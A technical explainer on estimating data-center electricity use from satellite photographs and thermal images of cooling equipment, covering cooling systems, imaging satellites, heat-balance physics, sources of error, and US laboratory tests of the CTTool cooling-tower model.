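# Estimating data-center electricity use from satellite images of heat and cooling equipment

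## How data centers shed heat and what satellites can see of it

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. The largest, which train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, typically use tens to hundreds of megawatts (MW) of electricity, and sites of a gigawatt (1,000 MW) are starting to appear. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat inside the building. Rows of fan-driven machines on the roof or in the yard usually remove it. Satellites can photograph these machines, and some can also measure how warm they are. Without the owner's help, researchers use both kinds of image to estimate how much electricity a site uses or could use.

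Outsiders want to know how much electricity data centers use for different reasons. Data centers may take 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% now, according to an industry forecast in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Households worry about their bills, and E&E News' *White House eyes data center agreements amid energy price spikes* described a draft compact under which developers would pay the full cost of the new power generation they need. Outsiders cannot rely on company statements alone. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but the Federation's analyst saw them nearing completion only in images from August. Analysts also want to estimate the computing capacity of rival countries. Epoch AI's *AI data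 centers*, a page by a research group that tracks the growth of AI, lists a November 2026 report on what one Huawei site reveals about China's shortage of computing. Some people want international limits on AI. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that large computing clusters are physically detectable, which makes them easier to monitor than data or algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would set limits measured in computing operations and track chips. Another proposal would cap AI computing by the electrical power it uses, in megawatts, so each party would need a way to check the other's power use.

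### From the grid to the outside air

Most data centers take their electricity from the grid. High-voltage lines run to a substation at the edge of the site, where transformers lower the voltage, and cables carry the power to the buildings. Inside, batteries cover short interruptions, and power supplies convert the current to the low voltages that chips need. Each of these steps wastes a little electricity as heat. The chips turn almost all the rest into heat as current flows through their billions of transistors. Computation stores no energy, and the signals that carry the results out of the building contain very little.

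Data centers cool their servers by blowing air through the racks or pumping liquid through metal plates on the chips. At most large sites, a loop of water or refrigerant then carries the heat to outdoor equipment, which releases it into outside air or water. Engineers call this last step heat rejection.

Some sites also burn gas in their own turbines, and nearly all keep backup generators, usually diesel, for power cuts. Both complicate a thermal image. Turbine exhaust carries heat from burning fuel rather than from servers, so a bright spot over the turbines is evidence about the power supply. An analyst who added it to the heat from the cooling equipment would overestimate how much computing the site does.

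### Capacity, draw and overhead

A data center's "power" can refer to several quantities. IT power is the electricity that only the servers, storage and network equipment use. Facility power is all the electricity the data center uses, including cooling and electrical losses. Either can be given as capacity, which is the most the site is equipped to use, or as draw, which is what it uses at a given moment.

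Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the usual link between IT power and facility power. It is the facility's energy use over some period divided by the energy use of its IT equipment over the same period, so a PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the group's database of AI data centers, also uses a "peak PUE", which is facility capacity divided by IT capacity. Peak PUE tends to be a little higher than average PUE because cooling equipment works hardest on hot summer days.

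Suppose a site's computing equipment can use at most 100 MW, and that on the hottest day the designers planned for, cooling and losses would add 30 MW. The site has an IT capacity of 100 MW, a facility capacity of 130 MW and a peak PUE of 1.3. Over a year, the computing equipment averages 75 MW and the facility 90 MW, for a PUE of 1.2. During one hour on a cool night, with many servers idle, the computing equipment draws 60 MW and the facility 68 MW, for a PUE of about 1.13. An analyst who counts the cooling units in a photograph is estimating the 130 MW capacity, while one who takes a thermal image that night is estimating the 68 MW draw, so their answers could differ by almost a factor of two and both be right.

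The overhead varies widely from site to site. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. Google averaged a PUE of 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW and more. A facility drawing 130 MW could therefore have an IT power of anywhere from about 90 MW (at a PUE of 1.44) to 119 MW (at 1.09). The 96 sites in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* have a combined IT capacity of 15.1 GW, and the group puts total facility power 20–50% higher, or between 18 and 23 GW. An agreement that caps megawatts would have to specify whether the cap applies to IT power or total facility power.

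### Cooling equipment and how it looks from above

Heat-rejection systems differ mainly in whether they evaporate water. Dry systems release all their heat as sensible heat, which warms the air. Evaporative systems also release latent heat, which the vapor carries away without warming the air. Thermal cameras detect warm surfaces, so two sites that shed the same amount of heat can look quite different in thermal images.

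An **air-cooled chiller** is a refrigeration unit that takes heat from the building's water. Its compressor pumps refrigerant through coils, and fans blow outside air across them to carry the heat away. From above, each chiller is a long box with a grid of small fans on top, and many of them stand in rows beside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each unit at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and OpenAI are building. The Federation judges that fans this small are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 cm per pixel.

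A **dry cooler** cools liquid without refrigeration. Fans push outside air past finned tubes carrying the warm liquid, which can never become colder than that air. *Cooling Towers*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, says that air-cooled exchangers can economically bring water to within about 11 °C of the outside temperature and that they take up a relatively large area of ground. That is cold enough for servers that tolerate warm coolant. In an image, a bank of dry coolers looks much like a bank of air-cooled chillers, because the chillers' compressors, which dry coolers lack, are hidden inside the casing. The difference matters for an estimate because compressors use a lot of electricity.

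In a **mechanical draft cooling tower**, nozzles spray warm water over a honeycomb of sheets or bars while fans move air through it. Some of the water evaporates, cooling the rest to within 2 or 3 °C of the wet-bulb temperature. This is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, and it is lower than the ordinary air temperature unless the air is saturated. A tower therefore does more cooling on less ground than equipment that doesn't use evaporation. Seen from above, induced-draft towers, which have their fans where the air leaves, form rectangular blocks with a few large round openings, each several feet across. Epoch AI measured fans 5.5 m in diameter on Google's towers in Omaha. Forced-draft towers have their fans at the air inlet, often low on one side, where a satellite may miss them.

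Cooling towers also produce visible plumes, but there is no simple relationship between the size of a plume and how busy the data center is. According to ASHRAE's chapter, the split between latent and sensible heat shifts with the temperature and humidity of the incoming air, so the same heat load evaporates different amounts of water on different days, and plumes are densest in cool weather regardless of load. The size of a tower doesn't indicate the load either, because a tower passes on exactly as much heat as the building sends it, and a larger one just returns colder water. A site with twice as many towers may do twice the computing, but it may instead have spare units or be designed for cooler water.

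**Hybrid systems** combine wet and dry cooling to save water or thin the plume. ASHRAE describes one design that evaporates water only in certain summer periods and runs completely dry once the air falls below a set point between about 10 and 21 °C. The same unit can therefore give off moist air in July and warm, dry air in January. It may look like a cooling tower or a dry cooler, and an analyst cannot tell from its shape which mode it is in.

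Real sites mix these types. The Colossus data center of the AI company xAI, in Memphis, has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Many sites with cooling towers also have water-cooled chillers, which are usually indoors, where satellites can't see them. Even experienced analysts can misidentify the type. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are even harder to assess because they have no obvious fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

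Before counting anything, analysts have to be sure that the building is a data center. From above, a data center's main hall looks like a warehouse because both are very large and have flat, pale roofs. Cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together suggest a data center, while trucks and loading bays along the edges with nothing else around suggest a warehouse. The generators appear as rows of thin rectangles along the walls, without the fans seen on chillers. A substation in the United States is usually an open gray lot with transformers and steel frames, but in China and the Emirates it is often inside a building.

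### The satellites

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight and produce images much like photographs. Thermal satellites record the infrared radiation that surfaces give off at everyday temperatures, which analysts use to estimate surface temperature. Thermal sensors work at night, but clouds block both kinds. Four sources of images are most useful for studying data centers.

| Images | Pixel size | Revisit time | Status in late 2026 |
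|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial optical (Airbus, Vantor and others) | About 30 cm | On order, if the sky is clear | On sale |
| Sentinel-2, optical | 10 m | About 5 days | Working; free |
| Landsat 8 and 9, thermal | 100 m | 16 days each, 8 days together | Working; free |
| HotSat-2 and HotSat-3, mid-wave thermal | 3.5 m (HotSat-2) | On order | HotSat-2 in commercial service; HotSat-3 has returned its first images |

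The uses of each image source depend largely on its pixel size, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 30 cm, a 5.5 m tower fan is about 18 pixels across and a one-meter chiller fan about three, so an analyst can count them. Commercial operators charge from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer for such images. In images from Sentinel-2, a European mission, the same tower fan is smaller than one pixel. Epoch AI uses the free Sentinel-2 images to date when land was cleared and roofs were completed, and buys the sharper commercial images for the cooling equipment.

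The difference in resolution between the two thermal sources is larger. Khazna's site in Ajman has a planned footprint of 100,000 square meters, for 20 halls of 5 MW each. That area covers ten pixels in a Landsat thermal image and more than 8,000 in a HotSat-2 image. With ten pixels, a hot bank of chillers blends into the roof and the parking lot beside it. The US Geological Survey (USGS) resamples Landsat's thermal data to 30 m before delivering them, so the images look sharper than the original measurements.

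Landsat's strength is its regularity. Landsat 8 and 9 follow the same 16-day cycle eight days apart, and new images are online within six hours. However, the satellites are old enough to cause some worry. In October 2025 a fault in the solar-array drive put both of Landsat 9's instruments into safe mode, and controllers began to recover the spacecraft three days later, according to USGS's *ECCOE Landsat Quarterly Calibration and Validation Report*. With one satellite out, the interval between images doubles from eight days to 16. Landsat 9 was taking images again in October 2026, including the optical image in NASA's *Floodwaters Overwhelm Thailand* (2026). The older Terra satellite, whose ASTER instrument supplied thermal images with 90 m pixels, has just finished its scientific work, according to NASA's *Terra Science Ends on December 1, 2026*.

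The fine thermal images come from one British company, SatVu. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, had 3.5 m pixels and a temperature sensitivity better than 2 °C, according to SmallSat News (2023), but ESA's *About HotSat-1* reports that it worked only from June to December 2023. SatVu had no replacement in orbit until HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026. *Satellite*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's register of spacecraft, lists HotSat-2 in an orbit that crosses the equator at local noon, so it also passes over the night side near midnight. The midnight pass is more useful for estimating electricity use because the sun is not heating the roofs. Commercial service began in June, and SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported the first HotSat-3 images in early December.

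SatVu's images mostly show whether a site is running. In SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite*, the company summarizes the question it uses its images to answer as "is it on or off, hot or not". One of the first HotSat-2 images, published in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), showed activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the first refined products from domestic crude. Detecting that activity is a real achievement, but it is far from estimating a site's electricity use in megawatts.

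More thermal satellites may follow. ESA's *SkyBee-1's First Satellite Image* shows a night-time temperature map of Tokyo from a constellr satellite, with detail down to single buildings. Hydrosat has two programs that are still plans. In September 2026 it announced Osiris, a constellation that would combine high-resolution thermal images with daily revisits (Hydrosat, 2026), and in November it announced Nyktòs, for governments that want their own thermal intelligence.

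## How large the heat signal should be: the physics

How well a thermal image can measure a data center's power use depends on how heat leaves the site. In the simplest case, a data center that draws a steady 100 MW sheds all of it as heat through its outdoor cooling equipment. Real sites lose a little elsewhere, for example from transformers. The equipment passes the heat to the air, and a satellite detects only the surfaces warmed along the way. Temperature differences in this section are in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius.

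### Heat carried off by air and water

For a dry cooler or an air-cooled chiller, the heat balance is short:

Q = ṁ × c × ΔT

The heat carried away by the air is Q = ṁcΔT, where Q is the heat rejected in watts, ṁ is the mass of air the fans move each second, c is the specific heat of air (about 1,005 joules to warm one kilogram by 1 K), and ΔT is the rise in the air's temperature. If the air leaves 10 K warmer than it came in, rejecting 100 MW takes about 10,000 kg of air per second, or roughly 8,300 cubic meters.

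The air can warm by more than 10 K. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) gives the example of dense AI racks that accept coolant at 45 °C. By a common rule of thumb, a dry cooler can bring its liquid to within 5 K of the outside air temperature, so it can supply these racks without a chiller until the air reaches 40 °C. On a 20 °C day, the cooler has enough margin that its fans could move half as much air and let it warm by 20 K. The site would still shed 100 MW, but its equipment would look much hotter.

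The heat balance gives facility power rather than IT power, because the electricity that runs the cooling system also ends up as heat. ASHRAE cites a traditional rule that for every four units of heat a chiller removes from a building, its compressor adds one. At that ratio, the 100 MW could be 80 MW from the computing equipment and 20 MW from the compressors. Newer compressors add much less, and racks with warm coolant may not need a compressor for most of the year. Measurements of the exhaust air cannot separate the computing equipment's heat from the compressors' heat.

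In a cooling tower the air also picks up water vapor, which adds a second term:

Q = ṁ × (c × ΔT + L × Δw)

L is the latent heat of water, about 2.43 million joules per kilogram, and Δw is the mass of vapor that each kilogram of air gains. The first term is the sensible heat and the second is the latent heat.

The latent term is usually much larger. ASHRAE's rule of thumb is that a tower at typical design conditions evaporates about 1% of its water flow for every 12.5 °F (6.9 K) of cooling. To shed 100 MW by cooling its water 6.9 K, a tower has to circulate about 3,400 kg of water a second, of which 34 kg evaporates. The vapor carries off about 84 MW, leaving 16 MW to warm the air. The tower evaporates about 3,000 tonnes of water a day.

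These proportions change with the weather. The table compares one tower on two days, with the same load (100 MW) and airflow (3,000 kg a second). It assumes the exhaust is saturated with vapor, which is true except at very light loads.

| | Mild day (20 °C, 50% humidity) | Freezing day (0 °C, 80% humidity) |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust temperature | 24 °C | 15 °C |
| Rise above outside air | 4 K | 15 K |
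| Sensible heat | 12 MW | 44 MW |
| Latent heat | 88 MW | 56 MW |
| Water evaporated per day | 3,000 tonnes | 1,900 tonnes |

The temperature difference between the tower's exhaust and its surroundings nearly quadruples from the first day to the second, although the load is the same. A dry cooler with the same airflow would warm the air by 33 K on both days. An analyst who doesn't know the temperature and humidity at the site, or who mistakes a tower for a dry cooler, can therefore misestimate the load by a large factor.

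### The small part that a satellite can detect

Warm surfaces radiate more than cool ones. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the difference for each square meter:

extra radiation = ε × σ × (T₁⁴ − T₀⁴)

T₁ and T₀ are the temperatures of the equipment and the background, in kelvins (K) above absolute zero. σ is the constant 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per K⁴. ε is the surface's emissivity, or how efficiently it radiates compared with an ideal radiator. With an emissivity of 0.95, equipment at 303 K (30 °C) emits about 57 more watts per square meter than a background at 293 K (20 °C). If the warm equipment covers 10,000 square meters, it radiates an extra 0.57 MW, or about 0.6% of the site's 100 MW.

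The remaining 99.4% leaves in the moving air, which thermal satellites can barely detect. Thermal sensors use wavelengths at which the atmosphere is nearly transparent, so that satellites can observe the ground. A gas that absorbs little at some wavelength also emits little at it, so the warm exhaust is nearly transparent too. Water vapor has a modest effect. Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues simulated the view through a cooling tower's exhaust and found that the vapor can change the tower's apparent temperature by up to 1 K (*Apparent temperature dependence on localized atmospheric water vapor*, 2008). Visible plumes contain liquid droplets, which absorb and emit far more, but plumes are a poor guide to the load.

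The exhaust also warms the neighborhood slightly. Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, cite an estimate of up to 6,000 watts per square meter for the heat leaving the footprint of one data center in Phoenix, several times the strength of midday sunlight. But they report that city air typically warms by only about 0.01 K for each watt per square meter, because turbulence carries the heat away. At that rate, 100 MW spread over a square kilometer, or 100 watts per square meter, would warm the air by about 1 K. This figure is rough, because in climate models the effect can vary up to tenfold depending on where the heat enters the air.

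Climate researchers sometimes estimate a city's waste heat from Landsat images by adding up the other flows of energy at the surface, such as sunlight and heat storage, and attributing the remainder to human activity. Li and colleagues point out that any error in estimating the other flows carries over into the remainder. The method looks especially unsuitable for data centers, because fans can blow heat into the air without first warming the ground, whose temperature the satellite measures.

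An analyst therefore has to rely on the equipment's own surfaces. Fan blades and the inside of a tower's throat, the opening around the fan, are better guides than the surrounding deck because they sit in the exhaust and take on nearly its temperature, while the deck's temperature also depends on the sky, the wind and any dew. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes software that Savannah River National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed with two partners to estimate heat loads at suspected weapons sites. Aleman and Garrett note that a remote sensor usually can't distinguish the throat from the deck, and that it can't see into the throat beyond about 45° from vertical. When the throat is visible, the software corrects its apparent temperature using 32,400 simulated combinations of tower, sky, plume and viewing angle. Estimates from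 the deck and the throat's outer wall alone are much less certain.

### Dilution in a 100 m pixel

When warm equipment covers only part of a pixel, the sensor averages its radiation with that of everything else there. For small temperature differences, the result is close to:

excess temperature of the pixel = f × excess temperature of the equipment

where f is the fraction of the pixel that the equipment covers. One Landsat thermal pixel covers 10,000 square meters. If the warm equipment happened to fill it exactly, the pixel would appear 10 K too warm. If the same square block sat at the corner where four pixels meet, each would be 2.5 K too warm. Cooling equipment often stands in long rows, and a strip 10 m wide and 1 km long could cover a tenth of each of ten pixels, warming each by only 1 K. In a HotSat-2 image, that strip would be nearly three pixels wide, so some pixels would contain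 only equipment and show the full 10 K.

Adding up the excess over the ten Landsat pixels recovers the whole signal, but it also adds up any error in the background temperature. If an analyst misjudges the normal temperature of the surrounding roofs and pavement by 0.5 K, the estimate will be off by about half.

Sensor noise is not what makes this difficult. USGS measured the noise of Landsat 9's thermal instrument at 0.07 K for a surface at 300 K, far less than a signal of 1 K. The larger errors arise in converting radiation to temperature. Arab, Mueller and colleagues, in *Enhancements to the USGS Landsat Level 2 surface temperature and emissivity product*, give the equation behind the standard Landsat product:

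radiation at the satellite = τ × [ε × B(T) + (1 − ε) × S] + A

B(T) is the radiation an ideal radiator at the surface's temperature would emit, and S is the sky's radiation, part of which the surface reflects upward. τ is the fraction that gets through the atmosphere, and A is the radiation the atmosphere emits toward the satellite. To solve for T, the analyst has to supply all the other quantities, including the emissivity. Under a clear sky, an error of 0.01 in emissivity changes the calculated temperature by roughly half a kelvin. An error of 0.02 over a pixel could therefore cancel or double the 1 K signal from the strip of coolers.

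Landsat's surface temperature product takes its emissivities from a global map based on images from 2000 to 2008, with adjustments for vegetation. Most large AI data centers are newer than that, so the map may give the emissivity of the site before construction. Even on ordinary land, Arab and colleagues report an average error of about −0.5 K and a scatter of 1 K in one check of Landsat 8 against ground instruments. They name wrong emissivities as the product's main limitation over land.

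Assuming the wrong emissivity causes the largest temperature errors on metal. *Refining the Urban Thermal Landscape* (2025) recalculated surface temperatures from a Landsat image of Kano, Nigeria, where many roofs are metal. The metal surfaces averaged about 40 °C with the standard emissivity of 0.96, but 59.5 °C with a value of 0.65, which suits rusted iron. In another satellite's images, the city's metal-roofed industrial estates looked about 5 K cooler than the rest of the city. The emissivities came from reference tables rather than measurements of the roofs, so the corrected temperatures are uncertain, but the standard value clearly makes metal look too cool. This matters for cooling equipment because its casings are often metal too. ASHRAE says that most factory-built cooling towers are galvanized steel.

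Sunlight and wind can produce temperature differences larger than the heat signal. Suppose the mid-morning sun delivers 700 watts per square meter. A dark roof that absorbs 80% of this takes in 560 watts per square meter, and a pale roof that absorbs 30% takes in 210. If each roof loses 20 watts per square meter for each kelvin it is above air temperature, a plausible rate in a light wind, the dark roof settles 28 K above the air and the pale one about 10 K above it. A stronger wind that raises the rate to 35 watts would reduce these figures to 16 K and 6 K. The difference between the roofs would shrink from about 18 K to 10 K even if the servers' electricity use stayed the same.

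Comparing images of the same site over time removes some of these errors. A roof's emissivity and color stay much the same from month to month unless dust, rain or snow changes them, so an analyst can track the temperature difference between the equipment and its surroundings without knowing either temperature exactly. But the equipment doesn't always get hotter when the servers work harder, so this difference is not always a good measure of power.

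### One temperature, many heat loads

Exhaust temperature alone often isn't enough to determine a data center's heat load, because the load also depends on airflow, which the image doesn't show. Suppose a satellite could measure the exhaust of a dry cooler perfectly and found it 10 K warmer than the outside air. The load would be 100 MW if the fans were moving 10,000 kg of air a second, 50 MW at 5,000 kg a second, and 25 MW at 2,500 kg a second.

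Airflow can vary this much because many cooling systems adjust their fans to hold the coolant at a set temperature. The fans speed up when the servers produce more heat and slow down when they go idle. A fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so running at half speed takes about an eighth as much power. Adjusting the fans this way tends to suppress the change in exhaust temperature that an analyst would want to see. With the coolant temperature fixed, a lighter load can even make the exhaust slightly warmer, because slower air spends longer among the hot coils.

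Some sites switch off whole units instead of slowing them all. The number of warm units then follows the load more closely, and an image with 3.5 m pixels may be sharp enough to count them. Ten units that are 10 K warmer than their surroundings look the same in a Landsat pixel as twenty that are 5 K warmer.

Cooling towers add another unknown, the flow of water. The heat they shed equals the water flow times the water's specific heat times its drop in temperature. Aleman and Garrett write that the exhaust temperature follows the heat load, but that an analyst must also know or estimate the weather and the water flow. Their software starts with an assumed temperature for the water entering the tower, calculates how warm the exhaust or deck should be, and adjusts the assumed temperature until the result matches the image. When the fans are on, the user has to supply the flows of both air and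 water, and the image alone can't correct a wrong value for either.

When the fans are off, the software has to calculate the airflow from buoyancy and wind. Aleman and Garrett report that towers at suspected weapons sites often run for long periods without fans while warm water circulates through them. Warm, moist air then rises slowly through the tower, and wind on one side can increase the flow there and reduce or stop it on the other. Because so little air carries heat away, a tower can look warm while giving off little heat. Tests on towers with known heat loads have measured the resulting errors.

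Because fans have a maximum speed, the exhaust temperature still puts an upper limit on the heat a site is shedding. If an analyst knows from a photograph that a site's dry coolers can move at most 10,000 kg of air a second, and the exhaust is 10 K warmer than the outside air, the site can't be shedding more than 100 MW through them. It could be shedding much less, so the analyst needs separate evidence of how fast the fans are running to estimate the actual amount.

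### Night images and the limits of a snapshot

Night images avoid much of the contrast between dark and pale roofs. Late night is better than evening because concrete and asphalt release stored heat for hours after sunset. Aleman and Garrett's software assumes the image was taken late at night, when the deck's temperature changes slowly enough to treat as steady. Some errors remain because surfaces that face a clear sky can cool below the air temperature, dew and frost release heat as they form, and low-emissivity metal reflects the cold sky and looks colder than it is.

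Landsat makes little use of this advantage. It usually passes over between 10:00 and 10:30 a.m. local time, and USGS produces the standard temperature product only when the sun is less than 76° from vertical. Anyone using a night image has to correct for atmosphere and emissivity themselves. Arab and colleagues say that USGS plans to lift this restriction when it reprocesses the Landsat archive in the late 2020s. HotSat-2 already passes over near midnight.

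Even a good night image doesn't show how much electricity the site uses during the day. Masanet explains that cool outside air lets many data centers turn off their chillers, so a facility may use less electricity at midnight than at noon even if its servers are equally busy.

Stored heat can also make the heat a site releases differ from the energy it uses at a given time. In ordinary buildings the difference can be large. Li and colleagues cite a simulation in which the hourly ratio of heat released to energy used ranged from below zero to well above one. Data centers can't delay the release of heat for as long, because their servers produce so much of it. Masanet calculates that the chilled-water loop of a site with 100 MW of IT capacity holds at most about 1.5 million liters. Warming all of that water by 5 K would absorb 100 MW of heat for only about five minutes.

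Some sites, however, have large tanks of chilled water, which Masanet says they can fill and discharge to reduce their peak demand on the grid. A 10,000 cubic meter tank whose water warms by 10 K absorbs about 116 megawatt-hours of heat, more than the 100 MW site produces in an hour. If the operator chills the tank at night and draws on it in the afternoon, the outdoor equipment sheds more heat than the servers produce at night, and less in the afternoon. An analyst using a midnight image would then overestimate the computing load.

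Wind changes surface temperatures and plumes from minute to minute, which limits how well an analyst can interpret an image even under a clear sky. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies*, which covers six field studies of two large towers at a nuclear power plant, found that a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere could reproduce a plume well if the plume was large and the weather was known and steady. The model was less accurate when the wind was gusty or the plume was small. Data centers usually have many small towers, so their plumes are likely to be harder to model.

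An analyst has no direct measurement between images. Garrett, in *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing*, says that continuous thermal imaging of a power plant isn't feasible from aircraft or satellites and proposes filling the gaps with simulation. Simulation is reasonable for the warm water a power plant discharges, because the water's movement depends on winds and currents. But a data center's electricity use depends on what its operators and customers choose to run, which a physical model can't predict.

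## Experiments on cooling towers with measured heat loads

Since the late 1990s, US government laboratories have checked remote estimates of waste heat against on-site measurements. Their sponsors were interested in power stations and suspected weapons sites, but evaporative cooling towers work the same way at data centers.

### The Multispectral Thermal Imager

The Department of Energy funded the Multispectral Thermal Imager (MTI), a demonstration satellite that was photographing power stations by June 2000. Its visible pixels were 5 m wide and its thermal pixels 20 m, a fifth of the width of Landsat's thermal pixels. One of its purposes was to find out how much heat industrial sites discard. *Ground Truth Measurements Plan for the Multispectral Thermal Imager (MTI) Satellite*, by Garrett, Kurzeja and colleagues, describes one method for heat discarded into lakes, rivers and bays and another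 for heat released into the air through cooling towers. Neither method works from images alone. The method for towers also needs local weather data, the tower's specifications and a three-dimensional simulation of the air flow.

The team tested MTI on five nuclear power stations that shed their heat in different ways. Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, discharged warm water into the Atlantic. Comanche Peak in Texas and H. B. Robinson in South Carolina used lakes, Turkey Point in Florida used a network of canals, and Vogtle in Georgia had two large natural draft towers, which rely on rising warm air instead of fans. With the operators' permission, staff from Savannah River National Laboratory measured the weather, the water temperatures and the air inside the towers. According to Garrett, about two years of imaging produced 10 to 33 good images of each station, or one every three to ten weeks.

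The heat output of a station that discharges into open water, like that of a cooling tower, can be calculated from the water's flow and its change in temperature. *Multispectral Thermal Imager Project*, a web page about the satellite's work, quotes Jack Hills of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who explains that an analyst working from an image needs the flow and temperature of the discharged water before it mixes with the rest. After it mixes, the analyst can only add up the extra heat in the surface layer, whose thickness depends on the wind.

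The satellite temperatures had sizable errors. *Assessment of MTI Water Temperature Thermal Discharge Retrievals with Ground Truth* (2002) compares 16 images of Pilgrim with readings from buoys. After allowing for errors in the buoy readings, it puts the satellite's error at 2.7–3.4 °C for individual buoys and 1.7–2.7 °C for several buoys combined. A satellite measures only the top film of the water, which Garrett and colleagues say is typically 0.5–1 °C cooler than the water just below it, and as much as 3 °C cooler when the water is heated. If a station warms its cooling water by 10 °C, an error of 2 °C in that rise changes the heat estimate by 20%, even if the analyst knows the flow exactly. Some of the error cancels when the analyst compares the discharge with unheated water in the same image.

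MTI's pixels were too coarse for the smaller, fan-driven towers that data centers use. One cell of such a tower (a fan and the section beneath it) may be only 8.5 m square, less than a fifth of the area of a 20 m pixel. Researchers therefore used thermal cameras in helicopters to study these towers in detail.

### How CTTool turns an image into a heat estimate

Aleman and Garrett write that mechanical draft towers at suspected weapons sites often appear to discharge much less heat than their design allows, and that hardly any experimental data existed on towers at such low loads. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images for the US government, therefore paid for measurements in 2004 and 2005 on three towers at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. The site's laboratory used the measurements to test and improve its CTTool software.

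CTTool has an outer model for the image and an inner model for the tower. The outer model first traces lines of sight, using the tower's dimensions and the direction of view, and calculates how much of the visible area is throat, how much is solid deck and how much is shroud, the cylinder around the fan. Some towers also have a water deck, an open surface where hot water spreads out before falling through small holes. Aleman and Garrett expect better estimates from these towers because the incoming water is directly visible to the camera.

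The program then passes an assumed temperature for the water entering the tower to the inner model. In a counterflow tower, where air rises against falling water, the inner model divides the fill (the honeycomb or bars that spread the water out) into thin horizontal slices. For each slice, it calculates how much water evaporates and how the water and air temperatures change. In a cross-flow tower, the air moves sideways through the falling water, so the model needs a two-dimensional grid. For both types, the model calculates the temperature and humidity of the exhaust and the temperature of the water leaving the tower.

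Next, the outer model calculates how warm the deck and shroud should be, given the exhaust, the weather and the night sky. It averages the temperatures of all the visible parts, weighted by area, and compares the average with the image. The program adjusts the water temperature until the two match. The estimate is the heat that then passes from water to air in the inner model.

An analyst who doesn't know the water flow can have CTTool estimate it from the deck area. In effect, this assumes that the operator runs the tower in a typical way, which is questionable at the sites the NGA cared about.

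When the image is sharp enough to isolate the throat, the analyst can match the exhaust temperature alone and ignore the deck. The temperature a camera records there differs somewhat from the true exhaust temperature because the fan blades reflect some of the cold sky, the walls of the opening reflect radiation onto one another, and the vapor above absorbs and emits a little. CTTool corrects for this with a seven-input formula fitted to the differences between apparent and true temperature in 32,400 simulations run by researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2009) reports corrections of roughly 1 to 9 K. *Radiometric modeling of cavernous targets* (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2007) compares an earlier version of the model with helicopter images of a working tower at Savannah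 River.

The sample inputs in CTTool's manual describe a thermal camera about 100 m up, viewing fan blades with an emissivity of 0.90 on a humid evening with the air at 23 °C. According to the formula, the throat would appear 1.8 K too cold if the camera averages over the blades and the opening, and 0.8 K too cold if it can distinguish the opening from the blades. If the blades had an emissivity of 0.5, as bare metal might, the 1.8 K error would grow to 6.1 K. An analyst who doesn't know what the blades are made of could therefore be wrong by several degrees.

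### Tests with fans on and off

The first of the three towers, in the site's F-Area, had six cells, and operators left the fans off in some of them for long periods. According to *2004 Savannah River Cooling Tower Collection*, the laboratory measured the temperature of the water entering and leaving, the air temperature and humidity inside and outside the tower, the wind, and the exhaust speed. Helicopters took thermal images. The researchers had to check the operators' logbooks to find out which fans had been running. In 2005 they also took measurements at towers in the site's H-Area and A-Area.

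Aleman and Garrett compared how much the water cooled in the tower with how much CTTool calculated it should cool. At a given water flow, a 20% error in this cooling is a 20% error in the heat output. These are the results for the two cells with published statistics:

| Cell and fan | Average cooling, measured | Average cooling, simulated | Typical error of one reading | Error as share of measured average |
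|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Area cell 1, fan on | 3.18 °C | 3.17 °C | 0.60 °C | 19% |
| F-Area cell 1, fan off | 0.81 °C | 0.73 °C | 0.53 °C | 65% |
| H-Area cell 2, fan on | 3.55 °C | 2.99 °C | 0.77 °C | 22% |
| H-Area cell 2, fan off | 1.31 °C | 1.30 °C | 0.69 °C | 53% |

Two of the averages are almost exact, and the worst is 16% too low. Single readings are much less accurate, with a typical error of about a fifth when the fan is on and more than half when it is off. With the fan off, there is less heat to measure, and the airflow is harder to calculate. The F-Area fan-off data alone contain 8,079 readings over 12 weeks, so a few odd days can't explain the large errors.

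The H-Area result with the fan on is a reason for caution about tuning such models, because the new version of CTTool was less accurate than an earlier version in this case, though more accurate in the other three. The earlier version had simulated an average of 3.48 °C for this case, with a typical error of 0.45 °C. For A-Area, which had a cross-flow tower with six fans, Aleman and Garrett present graphs of about two dozen observations but give no error statistics.

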